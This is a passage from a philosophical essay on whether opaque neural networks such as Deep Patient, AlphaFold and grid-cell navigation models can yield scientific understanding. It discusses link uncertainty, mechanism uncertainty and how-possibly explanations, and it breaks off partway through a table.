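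An engineer who has a neural network's weights and an input picture can, at least for a smaller network, compute the value of every unit and the output. The engineer still would not know why the network classified the picture correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Creel concludes that we lack functional transparency for such networks. She also points out that engineers know the algorithm that trains a network, but usually not the one that the trained network follows.

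Paul Humphreys, who introduced much of this vocabulary, recommended that scientists stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks Humphreys gives up too early, because scientists who cannot have full transparency may still get the kind a particular task requires.

### Sullivan's argument

Sullivan's case for explaining with opaque networks has three premises:

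1. In simple models, not knowing the implementation does not prevent us from understanding the target.
2. We know more about neural networks than their inputs and outputs, so they are not black boxes at the highest level.
3. Networks that are equally opaque differ greatly in how far they help us understand their targets.

She concludes that what limits our understanding is link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target, and not opacity.

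Sullivan supports the first premise with Schelling's model as well as the factorial. Our understanding of segregation does not depend on whether someone runs the model on a checkerboard, a Go board or a computer, or on which programming language they use. We also don't need to follow any particular counter around the board. Sullivan grants that such details would matter if they changed the overall result, but says they do not. Hayes's results make this less certain, since the rule for choosing an empty square sometimes mattered a great deal. Sullivan could reply that this rule is part of the model and not of its implementation. That is reasonable, but it shows that the line between model and implementation is harder to draw for Schelling's model than for a factorial, where a definition settles which answers are right.

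The second premise rests on what modellers know about training. They choose the network's structure and the data, and may use techniques such as dropout, which randomly leaves out units or connections during training to keep the network from fitting accidental quirks of the examples. But they cannot predict which parts of the data will matter most, or interpret the resulting weights.

Once a network is trained, modellers can learn a little more about it from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. Such a map might show that a network separates wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Joel Dudley, one of Deep Patient's makers, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks that modellers nevertheless know enough at a high level to make understanding possible.

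### Three opaque networks

Deep Patient is a network that condenses a patient's medical history into 500 numbers. The records used to train it covered 41,072 kinds of entry, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) deleted some entries at random and trained the network, one layer at a time, to restore them. The disease predictions come from other programs, one for each of 78 conditions, which the team trained on another 200,000 patients to predict from the 500 numbers who would develop the condition within a year. They tested the predictions on 76,214 further patients. No patient appeared in more than one group, although Sullivan describes the test patients as a subset of the roughly 700,000 whose records trained the network.

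The AUC, a standard measure of prediction, is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed a condition than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Averaged over the 78 conditions, the AUC was 0.773 with Deep Patient's numbers and 0.659 with the raw records. For schizophrenia it was 0.853.

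The team also reports that 92.9% of the predictions were correct, but few patients develop any given condition in a year, so a program that always predicted "no" would usually be right. Deep Patient's F-score, which measures how well a program finds the real cases without raising false alarms, was only 0.181 out of 1, though this was about twice the score for the raw records.

Some medical knowledge connects Deep Patient to its target. A physician removed conditions that no one could expect to predict from the records, such as HIV, which depends on behaviour. But the team used only the number of laboratory tests each patient had, not the results, and that number partly reflects what doctors suspected. The model predicted diabetes without complications poorly, with an AUC below 0.6. Miotto and colleagues suspect this is because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so the number of tests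 reveals little. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions. She thinks it can't explain why anyone falls ill until researchers find out which of its patterns reflect the disease itself.

She thinks a network that recognises skin cancer is much better linked to its target. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) began with a network that others had trained on 1.28 million ordinary photographs. They retrained it on 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases. They compared it with at least 21 dermatologists on images of growths that a biopsy had shown to be cancerous or harmless. One test used photographs of 33 melanomas and 97 harmless moles. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in every test, and it did better than most of the dermatologists.

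The link here is that doctors already know a good deal about how melanomas look and rely mainly on a mole's appearance when deciding whether to intervene. The network's makers trained it mostly on white skin, so it is unreliable for other patients, which Sullivan treats as a limit on its scope. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that Esteva and colleagues neither released their images nor tested the network on a public benchmark, so nobody else could check the reported accuracy.

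Sullivan's examples of what the melanoma network helps to explain include why a mole is more likely to be cancerous and why a doctor should take a biopsy. The network seems suited to explaining the doctor's decision, because the mole's appearance is the reason for that decision. But an irregular border is a sign of melanoma and does not cause it, so good evidence linking the two does not make the network an explanation of the cancer.

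At the other extreme is the network that Wang and Kosinski (2018) describe in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. They used photographs of white Americans from a dating website where people stated their orientation. Given five photographs of each person, their model could tell which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. They took this to support a theory about prenatal hormones, which predicts that gay men and lesbians will tend to have facial features less typical of their sex.

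In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang report that two other research teams replicated the result with independently collected data. The pattern in the photographs is therefore probably real, but replication does not connect it to hormones. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* examines composite faces made from the study's 35,326 photographs and points out that the "average" straight woman appears to wear eyeshadow. Wang and Kosinski themselves acknowledged that grooming was among the features involved, and hormones do not directly cause anyone to wear eyeshadow. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory, or against its claim about faces, and concludes that the link is extremely uncertain.

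### Does the comparison show that opacity is harmless?

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree with Sullivan that a model needs a link to its target, but they argue that the three networks cannot show that understanding the model is unnecessary, because all three are opaque and only the link varies. Similarly, a gardener who gives different amounts of water to three plants in the same dim room may learn that water matters, but should not conclude that light doesn't matter.

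To test whether opacity matters, we would need models that are equally well linked but differ in opacity. Weather forecasting may come close to providing them. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes neural networks that forecast four variables, such as temperature near the ground, on a grid covering the globe. The inputs are the same variables at two earlier times, plus some information about terrain and sunlight. Nobody doubts that earlier weather influences later weather. Yet someone with only the network's forecast of a storm learns little about why the storm formed, whereas a meteorologist with a physical model can look for the answer in how air and moisture moved.

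Sullivan can object that the two models are not equally well linked. We know that earlier weather influences later weather, but we lack evidence that the network's particular dependencies match those in the atmosphere. This objection is fair, but it is unclear how we could gather such evidence without knowing what the network's dependencies are.

Räz and Beisbart also think Sullivan's thesis is plausible only for weak kinds of understanding. An opaque network can make accurate predictions or suggest what to investigate next. It can also give people a better grasp of a subject as a whole, as a good classification of species does even if it explains nothing. Explanatory understanding, the kind Sullivan seems to have in mind, requires something close to a correct explanation of why the phenomenon occurs. They argue that we need to understand networks better than we do to gain this kind of understanding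 from them.

### Knowing the function and knowing some of its values

Their first objection concerns the factorial. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can state a short rule that gives the right answer for every whole number, but there is no such rule for recognising handwritten digits, a standard exercise for neural networks. The usual collection, MNIST, has 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and we know the right labels for 70,000.

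A factorial box would present a similar problem to someone who had never heard of factorials. Suppose it returns 1, 2, 6 and 24 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. It might be computing factorials, in which case it will return 120 for 5. It might instead be using this formula:

1 + (n − 1) + 3(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 11(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6

The formula also gives 1, 2, 6 and 24, but its next value is 67, so knowing some of a function's values is not enough to know the function.

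The function that the trained network computes is no easier to state. It differs from the ideal function wherever the network makes mistakes, and researchers sometimes cannot predict how a slight change to an image will alter the output. Räz and Beisbart see the same contrast with Schelling's model. Schelling chose rules simple enough for people to reason about, whereas a network's rules come from training and involve too many numbers for anyone to reason with.

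This defeats the comparison with the factorial, though perhaps not all of Sullivan's second premise. She says only that we must know a network's general task, and "say which digit this is" describes that task clearly enough. But a programmer can prove that a factorial program performs its task for every input. With a network, we have to infer this from a sample of cases, and the inference may fail for cases unlike those in the sample.

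### What a saliency map reveals

Räz and Beisbart also doubt that saliency maps reveal as much as Sullivan needs. A basic saliency map records how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. It therefore describes the network's behaviour only for inputs very close to the one it was made from.

A single unit shows how misleading this can be. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −4, a unit that turns negative sums into zero has a sum of 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 and an output of zero. A tiny change to either input leaves the sum negative and the output at zero, so a saliency map would mark both inputs as irrelevant. But the second input matters a great deal when the change is larger. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise both the sum and the output to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

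One could make maps for many inputs and generalise from them. For a complicated network this might take a huge number of maps, and each would have to be reliable. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for methods of making saliency maps. One scrambles the weights the network learned in training, and the other scrambles the training data so that there is nothing real to learn from them. A method that explains the network's behaviour should produce different maps after either change. Some widely used methods failed, even though their maps looked convincing.

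Saliency maps can still expose a bad network, for example by highlighting the snow behind the wolves. But a map that highlights the animal does not prove that the network is sound. The highlighted area may include several features, such as the animal's fur and its collar, and the map does not show how the network combines them. Creel discusses a related method, LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs similar to a given one. Its results, too, apply only to inputs close to the one chosen.

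### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that we do not know why neural networks generalise to new cases. They rely on a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels in several standard image collections, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "lorry". The networks still came to perform well on the training images. Since the labels no longer depended on what the images showed, the networks must have memorised the training examples. As one would expect, they failed on new images.

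The result was puzzling because it removed a traditional reason for expecting these networks to generalise. If a model is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data but fits its training data well, it has probably found a real pattern. The experiment showed that these networks were flexible enough to memorise arbitrary data. Yet when the labels were correct, the same kinds of network did well on new images, so they had done more than memorise. The measures of flexibility then in use could not explain the difference. Theorists have made progress since, but according to *learning mechanics*, an article from the AI company Imbue, there is still no unified account of why training works.

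Räz and Beisbart argue that if we don't know why a network succeeds, we can't tell whether it does so for reasons that would explain its target. The network may depend on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has no suitable connection to it in the world. Räz and Beisbart hope that better theory would help. They suggest that a network would be less likely to depend on such cues if mathematicians could prove a limit on how badly it will do on new cases.

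This hope seems too strong. Any such proof needs an assumption about where the new cases come from, and the obvious one is that they resemble the training cases. A network that identifies wolves by snow will then generalise well as long as new photographs also show wolves in snow, but it still gives no insight into wolves. The random-label experiment revealed a gap in our knowledge, but filling it would not necessarily show us which cues a network depends on.

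Sullivan's defenders can say that spurious cues are a problem of link uncertainty and have nothing to do with opacity. Räz and Beisbart anticipate this reply and answer that the missing knowledge is about the model, namely which features the network picks up and how it combines them for any input.

The dispute is easier to judge with two imaginary networks. Both correctly classify 95% of a set of test photographs of wolves and dogs, but one depends on snow and the other on the shape of the muzzle. We can discover that the first network depends on snow by editing snow into pictures and checking whether its classifications change, without knowing anything about wolves. But no study of the network would reveal that snow does not make an animal a wolf, because that is a fact about the world rather than the model. Snow is a spurious cue only because the network depends on it and it does not make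 an animal a wolf.

Suppose a zoologist establishes that wolves and dogs have differently shaped muzzles. This is excellent evidence for a link, but only for the network that depends on muzzles. Someone who has one of the two networks and knows only its score cannot tell whether the evidence applies to it. Schelling's readers never had this difficulty, because his rules show that the counters move in response to their neighbours. Räz and Beisbart are therefore right that link uncertainty and understanding of the model are not independent. To reduce link uncertainty, one has to know something about what the model's output depends on.

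We can tell the two networks apart without knowing how either computes its output. We could test them on photographs of wolves on grass, since the network that depends on snow would call nearly all of these wolves dogs. This test would give us a small part of what Creel calls functional transparency, which may be enough for many questions about wolves. For other questions, we need to know more about how the model works. David Kaplan requires the variables of a mechanistic model to correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and we couldn't check this for Deep Patient without first finding out what its 500 numbers stand for.

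### Ink, connections and asthma

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, argue that Sullivan's terms conflate things we should distinguish. They also think we can learn about a target by studying a network's hidden layers directly, because this can show how the network organises relevant information. Sullivan replies on three points in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*.

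The first concerns implementation. A traveller cares which places a map shows as connected, but not what colour its ink is. Shech and Tamir think that calling every unknown detail of a network "implementation" hides this difference, since some details are like the ink and others are like the connections. They add that details like the connections, which affect how the network approximates a function, can also be irrelevant in some contexts.

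Sullivan answers that whether a detail is relevant depends on what one wants to understand. A program that draws a map of the New York subway has to get the connections right, but for the map it does not matter whether the program computes or expresses them as a picture or in mathematical notation, or which programming language it is written in. The language could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how the program will behave in use, because some languages prevent certain faults that others allow. She therefore calls different kinds of opacity "a red herring".

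Shech and Tamir could accept all this and keep their distinction, since some details will matter for any given question and others will not. In the same reply, Sullivan says the central question is how to reduce link uncertainty for a given target, and which aspects of the model one has to know to do it. This brings her closer to Räz and Beisbart than her original thesis suggested. She still expects researchers to reduce link uncertainty largely through checks from outside the model, such as comparing several models or seeing whether different methods identify the same features as important.

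Shech and Tamir also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. A link can fail empirically, because the model has no real connection to its target, or because the data or the model misrepresent the target. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction and gives a medical example. Researchers developed a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, partly to help plan treatment. It predicted deaths accurately, but it classified patients with asthma as low risk, which they were only because of how hospitals already treated them.

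An example with invented numbers shows what went wrong. Suppose that without special care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of the others. If special care reduces the figure for asthma patients to 5%, the hospital's records will show that they die half as often as everyone else. A network trained on the records will correctly predict the risk with special care, but the doctors want to know the risk without it. If they send asthma patients home because of the low prediction, 20% of them may die.

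More test data from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because the predictions match what happens there. A doctor who learned that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably be suspicious at once. The case therefore seems to count against opacity more than Sullivan allows, though she suspects that it leaves her view intact. As with the wolves, however, the doctor would need to know only how asthma affects the network's predictions. Changing the entry for asthma in a few patients' records and running the network again would show this.

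The remaining disagreement is over what a network helps people understand. Shech and Tamir propose that the target is the relationships among the features that the data represent. On their view, Deep Patient may help us understand which entries in medical records go together, but we should not expect it to explain why a given entry predicts a disease. Sullivan accepts that this is sometimes true but objects that it would set networks apart from the rest of science, where people use models to learn about the world. She and Insa Lawler argue that a model can induce an explanation without being one, when researchers take a hypothesis from the model and support it with evidence from elsewhere.

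Sullivan agrees that networks do not support causal claims by themselves, so the two sides differ little on causes. But researchers can test a hypothesis only if they can state it. "People whose records fit a certain pattern tend to develop schizophrenia" gives them little to investigate until someone can describe the pattern.

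## Do opaque networks give how-possibly explanations at all?

Sullivan agrees that Deep Patient does not explain why anyone actually falls ill, but she thinks it can answer a how-possibly question, such as how it is possible to predict the development of a range of diseases. Räz and Beisbart reply that this question is about prediction. Someone who learns that hospital records are enough to forecast many conditions has learned something surprising about records and computer programs, but nothing about how those conditions could arise.

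A how-possibly explanation of a disease has to name something that could cause it. For example, a doctor might explain how a patient could have developed type 2 diabetes by saying that the patient's cells respond poorly to insulin and the pancreas cannot make enough extra insulin to compensate. In the form *◇(p because q)*, *p* is the diabetes and *q* is this combination of insulin problems. Deep Patient provides 500 numbers and a score for diabetes, none of which could be *q*.

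Researchers could get further by finding out what the score depends on. Suppose, to invent a case, that they delete a certain blood-pressure drug from patients' records and the predicted risk of diabetes falls. At least three explanations would fit:

| Possible explanation | If patients change drugs but see the doctor as often | If doctors test everyone equally often |
|---|---|---|
| The drug raises blood sugar | Their risk falls | The difference between patients remains |
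| Excess weight causes both high blood pressure and diabetes | Their risk stays the same | The difference remains |
| Patients on the drug see doctors more often, so doctors find more of their diabetes | Their risk stays the same | The difference disappears |

Each row gives a how-possibly explanation of why doctors diagnose diabetes more often in patients on the drug, and the other two columns show how to choose among them. But all three explanations come from medical knowledge, and the network gave the researchers only a new pattern to explain.

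### Mechanism uncertainty

Sullivan's view rests on the argument, made in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, that the machine-learning models scientists use are in effect highly idealised toy models. Philosophers use the term "toy models" for very simple models such as Schelling's checkerboard. Sullivan's argument would explain why machine-learning models can be useful although they bear little resemblance to their targets.

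In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, the philosopher Sara Pernille Jensen (2026) thinks this comparison leads us to expect too much, and that Sullivan overstates how far networks provide explanations, including how-possibly ones. A network discovers informational dependencies, where one piece of information helps to predict another, but we don't know the causal mechanisms behind them. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and thinks that it, rather than link uncertainty, keeps us from understanding the target. She concludes that networks are better seen as phenomenological models, which are firmly based on data but don't specify the mechanism.

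Scientists also use the term "phenomenological model". *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* describes such models as using correlations in observed data to predict the results of statistically similar experiments, and warns that they are hard to distinguish from mechanistic models. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison, but to argue that people who build machine-learning models mostly don't draw on the theory of the field concerned.

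Jensen is right that Schelling's model and Deep Patient have different gaps. Schelling had a mechanism but no evidence that it operated in any city. Deep Patient's makers had plenty of records but no mechanism, so its users know that a pattern holds among patients but not what produces it. Sullivan herself says that machine-learning models are driven by data rather than by theories or hypotheses. If so, it is hard to see how training a network could supply the *q* that a how-possibly explanation needs.

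The network that classified pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk is a good example of what Jensen's term describes. The dependency between asthma and low risk was real, and the danger came from not knowing that extra care produced it.

But networks can also have link uncertainty. A dependency that Wang and Kosinski's network found in white Americans' dating photographs may not hold for other people, or even for other photographs of the same people. Jensen's phrase "rather than link uncertainty" seems too strong here.

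Mechanism uncertainty also covers both not knowing whether one thing causes another and knowing that it does but not how. We can sometimes explain an effect without knowing how its cause produces it, as in Siegel and Craver's example of the balloon. If doctors established that the blood-pressure drug raises the risk of diabetes, they could attribute some cases of diabetes to the drug before they knew what it does in the body. Deep Patient's users lack the more basic knowledge of whether there is a causal link, because they do not know which entries in the records stand for causes.

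Sullivan could reply that her definition of link uncertainty is broad enough to include mechanism uncertainty. The same clinical trials might well reduce both. However, the broad definition hides the fact that someone who has a mechanism but no evidence for it already has a how-possibly explanation, while someone who only has evidence of a pattern does not.

### What a network's prediction contains

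Claus Beisbart reaches a similar conclusion in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* by asking what a network's prediction would need in order to explain what it predicts. He restates the prediction as an argument:

1. At the start, the target has the features recorded in the input.
2. Its later features depend on these in the way given by the function that the network computes.
3. Therefore, the target will later have the features given in the output.

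For a weather network, the first premise might give today's temperatures and pressures, and the conclusion tomorrow's. Explanations can have this shape too, but philosophers also require the premises to include a law of nature, cite causes, describe a mechanism, or use a pattern of argument that unifies many different phenomena, depending on their theory of explanation. The second premise does none of these in any obvious way, since it is only the claim that the network's function, whatever it is, gives the right answers.

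In an ordinary weather simulation, the corresponding premise includes the Navier–Stokes equations, which are laws of fluid flow. They also unify, because scientists use them to explain very different systems. A weather network may predict just as accurately, but nobody has reason to think the function it has learned applies to anything else. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives a reason to expect little unification even inside a single network. Training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions, and once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace them with one general solution.

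Beisbart allows that a network may still contain an explanation. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on observations of the planets' orbits, then searched for a simple formula that matched what part of it computed, and found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and they had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Researchers put much less into most networks, so they cannot tell whether those networks contain an explanation.

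He compares a scientist who trusts that a network contains an explanation to someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is. Such trust can be reasonable, but the person still doesn't know where the party is. The same goes for how-possibly explanations. "Some *q* in the network could explain this disease" is a much weaker claim than one that specifies *q*, and is of little use to a doctor.

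Running a model many times can yield more than a single prediction does. Beisbart discusses a study in which Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a statistical model of the earth's temperature with and without the human contribution to the energy entering the atmosphere. Only the run that included it reproduced the observed warming. This supports the claim that human emissions are a partial cause, and one can infer this without knowing how the model works internally. The inference requires, however, that the changed input is not a proxy for some other cause missing from the data. Climate scientists have independent reasons to think this condition holds. It may fail in the invented diabetes case, since deleting the drug from a record might lower the predicted risk only because people who take the drug tend to be heavier.

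### Why tigers are orange

Verreault-Julien is more hopeful. He accepts that opaque networks invite the objection from ignorance, but describes three ways they can still support a worthwhile how-possibly explanation, and illustrates each with a case.

In the first case, users know enough about what the network does. Biologists wonder why tigers are orange when green would seem to hide them better among plants. John Fennell and colleagues timed people as they searched for coloured spheres in pictures of a temperate forest and a semi-arid desert. They altered some pictures to imitate the sight of dichromats, which have two colour channels where humans have three. Most other mammals are dichromats and confuse red with green. A standard colour scale has 16,777,216 colours, far too many to test on people, so they trained a network on the colours they had tested and used it to predict search times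 for the rest.

The results suggested that tigers may have evolved orange fur because it hides them from dichromat prey, which see orange as green. On this account, there was little pressure to evolve green fur, since the prey could hardly tell the difference.

Verreault-Julien thinks the network was transparent enough for this purpose. Only the colour of the sphere varied between pictures of the same environment, and when the researchers timed people on 25 further colours, the results fitted the predictions. These results show that the network was accurate, but a completely opaque network could also be accurate. The simplicity of the task is a better argument, because colour was all the network had to go on and there was no equivalent of the snow behind the wolves. It is less certain that people looking at altered pictures are a good substitute for deer, a question Verreault-Julien sets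 aside.

Biologists supplied the parts of the explanation about natural selection and the eyesight of prey. The network supported one premise, that certain colours are hard for dichromats to find in a forest. Jensen could accept all of this, because the network contributed a dependency between colour and search time.

### Proteins of a virus

An explanation can also be worth pursuing before anyone has much reason to believe it. AlphaFold, a network from the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It did far better than its rivals in a 2020 competition, but its users cannot follow how it gets from the sequence to the shape. A protein's function depends on its shape, so researchers who had no measured shape for some SARS-CoV-2 proteins used AlphaFold's predictions instead.

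The drugs haloperidol and dextromethorphan act on the same receptors in human cells, and the coronavirus protein Nsp6 interacts with those receptors. Yet haloperidol seemed to reduce the production of virus, while dextromethorphan increased it. Researchers simulated how each drug would attach to AlphaFold's model of Nsp6 and found that they attach differently, which may explain their opposite effects. Another group used AlphaFold to predict how the Omicron variant's mutations changed the protein the virus uses to enter cells. They proposed that these changes partly explain why Omicron is more infectious, and added that their results needed checking by X-ray or electron microscopy.

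Verreault-Julien cites the time and money that scientists spend on AlphaFold's predictions as a sign that they are worth pursuing. This is weak evidence, because scientists also spend time and money on bad ideas. AlphaFold's record in the competition and the ease of comparing its predicted shapes with measured ones are better evidence. One group made this comparison for a different viral protein, Nsp2, using AlphaFold's prediction to guide and check their own microscope data. This gave them a complete structure, which suggested why some variants cause worse disease.

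These cases come closest to what Räz and Beisbart asked for. One explanation is that the drugs have opposite effects because they attach to Nsp6 in different ways. This describes parts and activities that could produce those effects. A chemist can state and test it without mentioning AlphaFold, so it matters little that nobody can follow how AlphaFold predicted the shape. As with the tigers, though, people constructed the explanation, using the network's output as one part of it.

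### Networks as models of the brain

Verreault-Julien's remaining case concerns vision, where the network is supposed to do more than supply pieces of an explanation. Networks with many layers recognise objects well and are relatively good at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas, so some neuroscientists have proposed them as candidate explanations of how the brain sees. But nobody fully understands how the networks recognise objects either.

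Verreault-Julien replies that we know at least one thing about all such networks, because mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like. For example, if a network has one input and its units turn negative sums into zero, the graph of its output is made of straight pieces. Each additional unit can add a bend, and with enough bends the graph can closely follow any continuous curve. So if a continuous function describes what the visual system does, some network can approximate it. On this view, it is mathematically possible that the brain's processing works as a network's does, even if we do not know whether it is causally possible.

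Verreault-Julien calls this only a first step, and it is a very small one. The theorem does not show that training would find the right network, or that the brain computes the same function as any network we have. It applies equally to functions that no brain computes, so it gives no reason to favour one account of vision over another. It also concerns only whether a network could match the brain's outputs, whereas a how-possibly explanation must specify what those outputs could be due to.

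Predicting recordings from real neurons looks like stronger evidence. In neural regression, researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's units to the activity of each recorded neuron, then test the fit on data they held back. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 2021 study that used this method on neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. The predictions were accurate, and the 2021 researchers concluded that their networks were excellent models of the region.

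Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such scores partly reflect how varied a network's activity is. They measure this variety by its effective dimensionality, calculated from the variance λ of each independent pattern in the units' activity:

(sum of all λ)² ÷ (sum of all λ²)

Four patterns with a variance of 1 each give 16/4 = 4. If one of the four has a variance of 9 instead, the result is 144/84, or about 1.7, because that pattern accounts for most of the variance. In the mouse study, each doubling of effective dimensionality raised the score by roughly the same amount. Two other groups found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

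Someone with fifty different curves to mix can match a new curve better than someone with five, even if none of the curves is related to what produced the new one. A high score may therefore show only that the network has many different curves to combine. The relationship between variety and score does not prove this, since brain activity may itself be highly varied, and a better model of the brain would then be more varied too. But a good score by itself shows only that one can predict the neurons' activity from the network's units under the conditions tested. It does not show that the network and the brain produce their activity in the same way, so it does not reduce uncertainty about the mechanism.

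### The dispute about grid cells

Another argument from networks to brains starts from the network's training task. If the network develops units that behave like real neurons, perhaps the neurons behave as they do because the brain performs the same task. This is a how-possibly explanation with a definite *q*, and researchers can state it without interpreting the network's weights.

The best-known case concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire whenever an animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice across the floor. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported that units with grid-like activity appeared in networks trained to navigate by path integration, which means keeping track of one's position from one's own movements. Several other prominent papers made similar claims.

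Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested the idea by training more than 11,000 networks to track movement around a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the networks' design and training, concentrating on settings like those that had produced grids before. They counted path integration as successful if the error was under 10 centimetres, and a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure. Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but few had such a unit.

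Whether grids appeared depended on the form of the output. They did not develop in networks trained to give their position as coordinates, or in networks whose output units each stood for a place and became steadily less active with distance from it. Grids appeared when researchers also required each output unit to be suppressed in a ring around its place, and then mainly with one formula for the ring. With a closely related formula, Schaeffer and colleagues searched the settings that theory favoured, and only one run in 1,086 did at least as well. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starts did worse.

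Activity near a point combined with suppression further away tends to produce regularly spaced patterns, much as local help and distant competition produce stripes in tiger bush. The researchers therefore set the spacing of the grid when they chose the width of the output pattern. Real grid cells come in several groups, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the next smaller group, but almost all the networks developed only one spacing. The output units were meant to represent real neurons called place cells, which have no ring of suppression.

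Some of these networks both path integrated and developed grids, so the two can occur together. But *◇(p because q)* also requires that the grids could occur because of path integration, and the evidence for that is poor. Most of the networks path integrated without developing grids. Defenders of the explanation had also found that simpler networks could develop grids when trained on the same kind of output without any information about movement. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Ila Fiete, one of the researchers, says that relaxing any of the special requirements on the output makes grids much less likely, although the networks still do the task. Someone who did not already know about grid cells would therefore have been very unlikely to predict them from these networks.

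Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had proposed one of the main versions of the explanation, objected that Schaeffer's team was accusing them of hidden fine-tuning. They said their theory already predicted which outputs would produce grids. They also said that outputs without the ring could work with the right settings, and that outputs with the ring worked over a range of widths.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the range of widths was only 11 to 13 centimetres. They had tried widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found the grids very sensitive to width. Increasing the number of units from 1,024 to 4,096, as in the other group's networks, did not change this. The new code for outputs without the ring used a more complicated network and a high rate of dropout, and produced square lattices rather than triangular ones. Reducing the dropout or changing the training method made the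 lattices disappear without harming path integration.

Sorscher's theory may still provide a how-possibly explanation, but a different kind from the one first claimed. It shows mathematically how outputs with a suppressed ring can produce grids, though Schaeffer and colleagues found that even suitable outputs often failed to do so in trained networks. Whether this could happen in a brain depends on whether the brain has similar outputs, which seems doubtful if place cells lack the ring.

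Other researchers have proposed a different *q*. In 2022 Xu and colleagues obtained lattices from outputs without the ring by adding a requirement to the training. The requirement was roughly that equal steps across the floor should change the units' activity by equal amounts. When they removed it, the lattices disappeared. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) develops a related idea. A brain that needed an evenly scaled map of its surroundings might have grid cells for that reason. This is a better how-possibly explanation than path integration alone, because the researchers tested the proposed cause by adding and removing it. To show that it is the actual explanation, they would need evidence from animals.

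## Explaining a neural network's own behaviour

Neuroscientists who train networks to navigate use the network as a model and the brain as its target. Researchers can also make the network itself the target and ask why it behaves as it does. This is a how-actually question, as it would be if the target were a city or a hillside. To answer it, they usually build a second, simpler model that people can understand. One can then ask all three kinds of question about that second model.

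The network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk can play both roles. Suppose researchers imitate it with a short list of rules, one of which gives a low score to anyone with asthma:

| Kind of question | The network as a model of patients | The rule list as a model of the network |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | How does the network turn a record into a score? | In what order do the rules apply? |
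| How-possibly | How could patients with asthma be less likely to die? | How could the network arrive at low scores for them? |
| How-actually | Why do fewer of them die in these hospitals? | Why does the network give them low scores? |

A full explanation of how the network turns a record into a score would also explain why it gives asthma patients low scores, so the how-the-model-works question has become a how-actually question about the network. Why fewer asthma patients die is still a different question. The rule list does not mention the special care they receive, so it can describe the network correctly and still mislead a doctor.

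### Three things to explain

"Why does the network do that?" can mean more than one thing. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. One may want to know why CLIP gave this output, and the answer is the label. One may also want to know how CLIP classifies images in general, and how that allows a label to override the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal structure found units that respond to both images and text.

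A further question is why training produced such units. OpenAI trained CLIP to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Captions probably often repeat words that appear in the photograph, so a network that could read would make fewer errors. This is a plausible how-possibly explanation, but the existence of the units alone does not confirm it.

People can sometimes explain a result of training without knowing how the network works. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives the example of face-recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and making the data more representative greatly reduced the gap. The unrepresentative data explain why the gap was so large, but not how the systems recognise faces.

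### Imitating the outputs

A surrogate is a simple model that researchers fit to a network's outputs. LIME fits a separate linear equation for each case, and the features with the largest weights count as the most important. Surrogates such as rule lists and small decision trees can imitate a network over its whole range of inputs.

Suppose a simplified pneumonia network uses only age and asthma, and predicts these risks of death:

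| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
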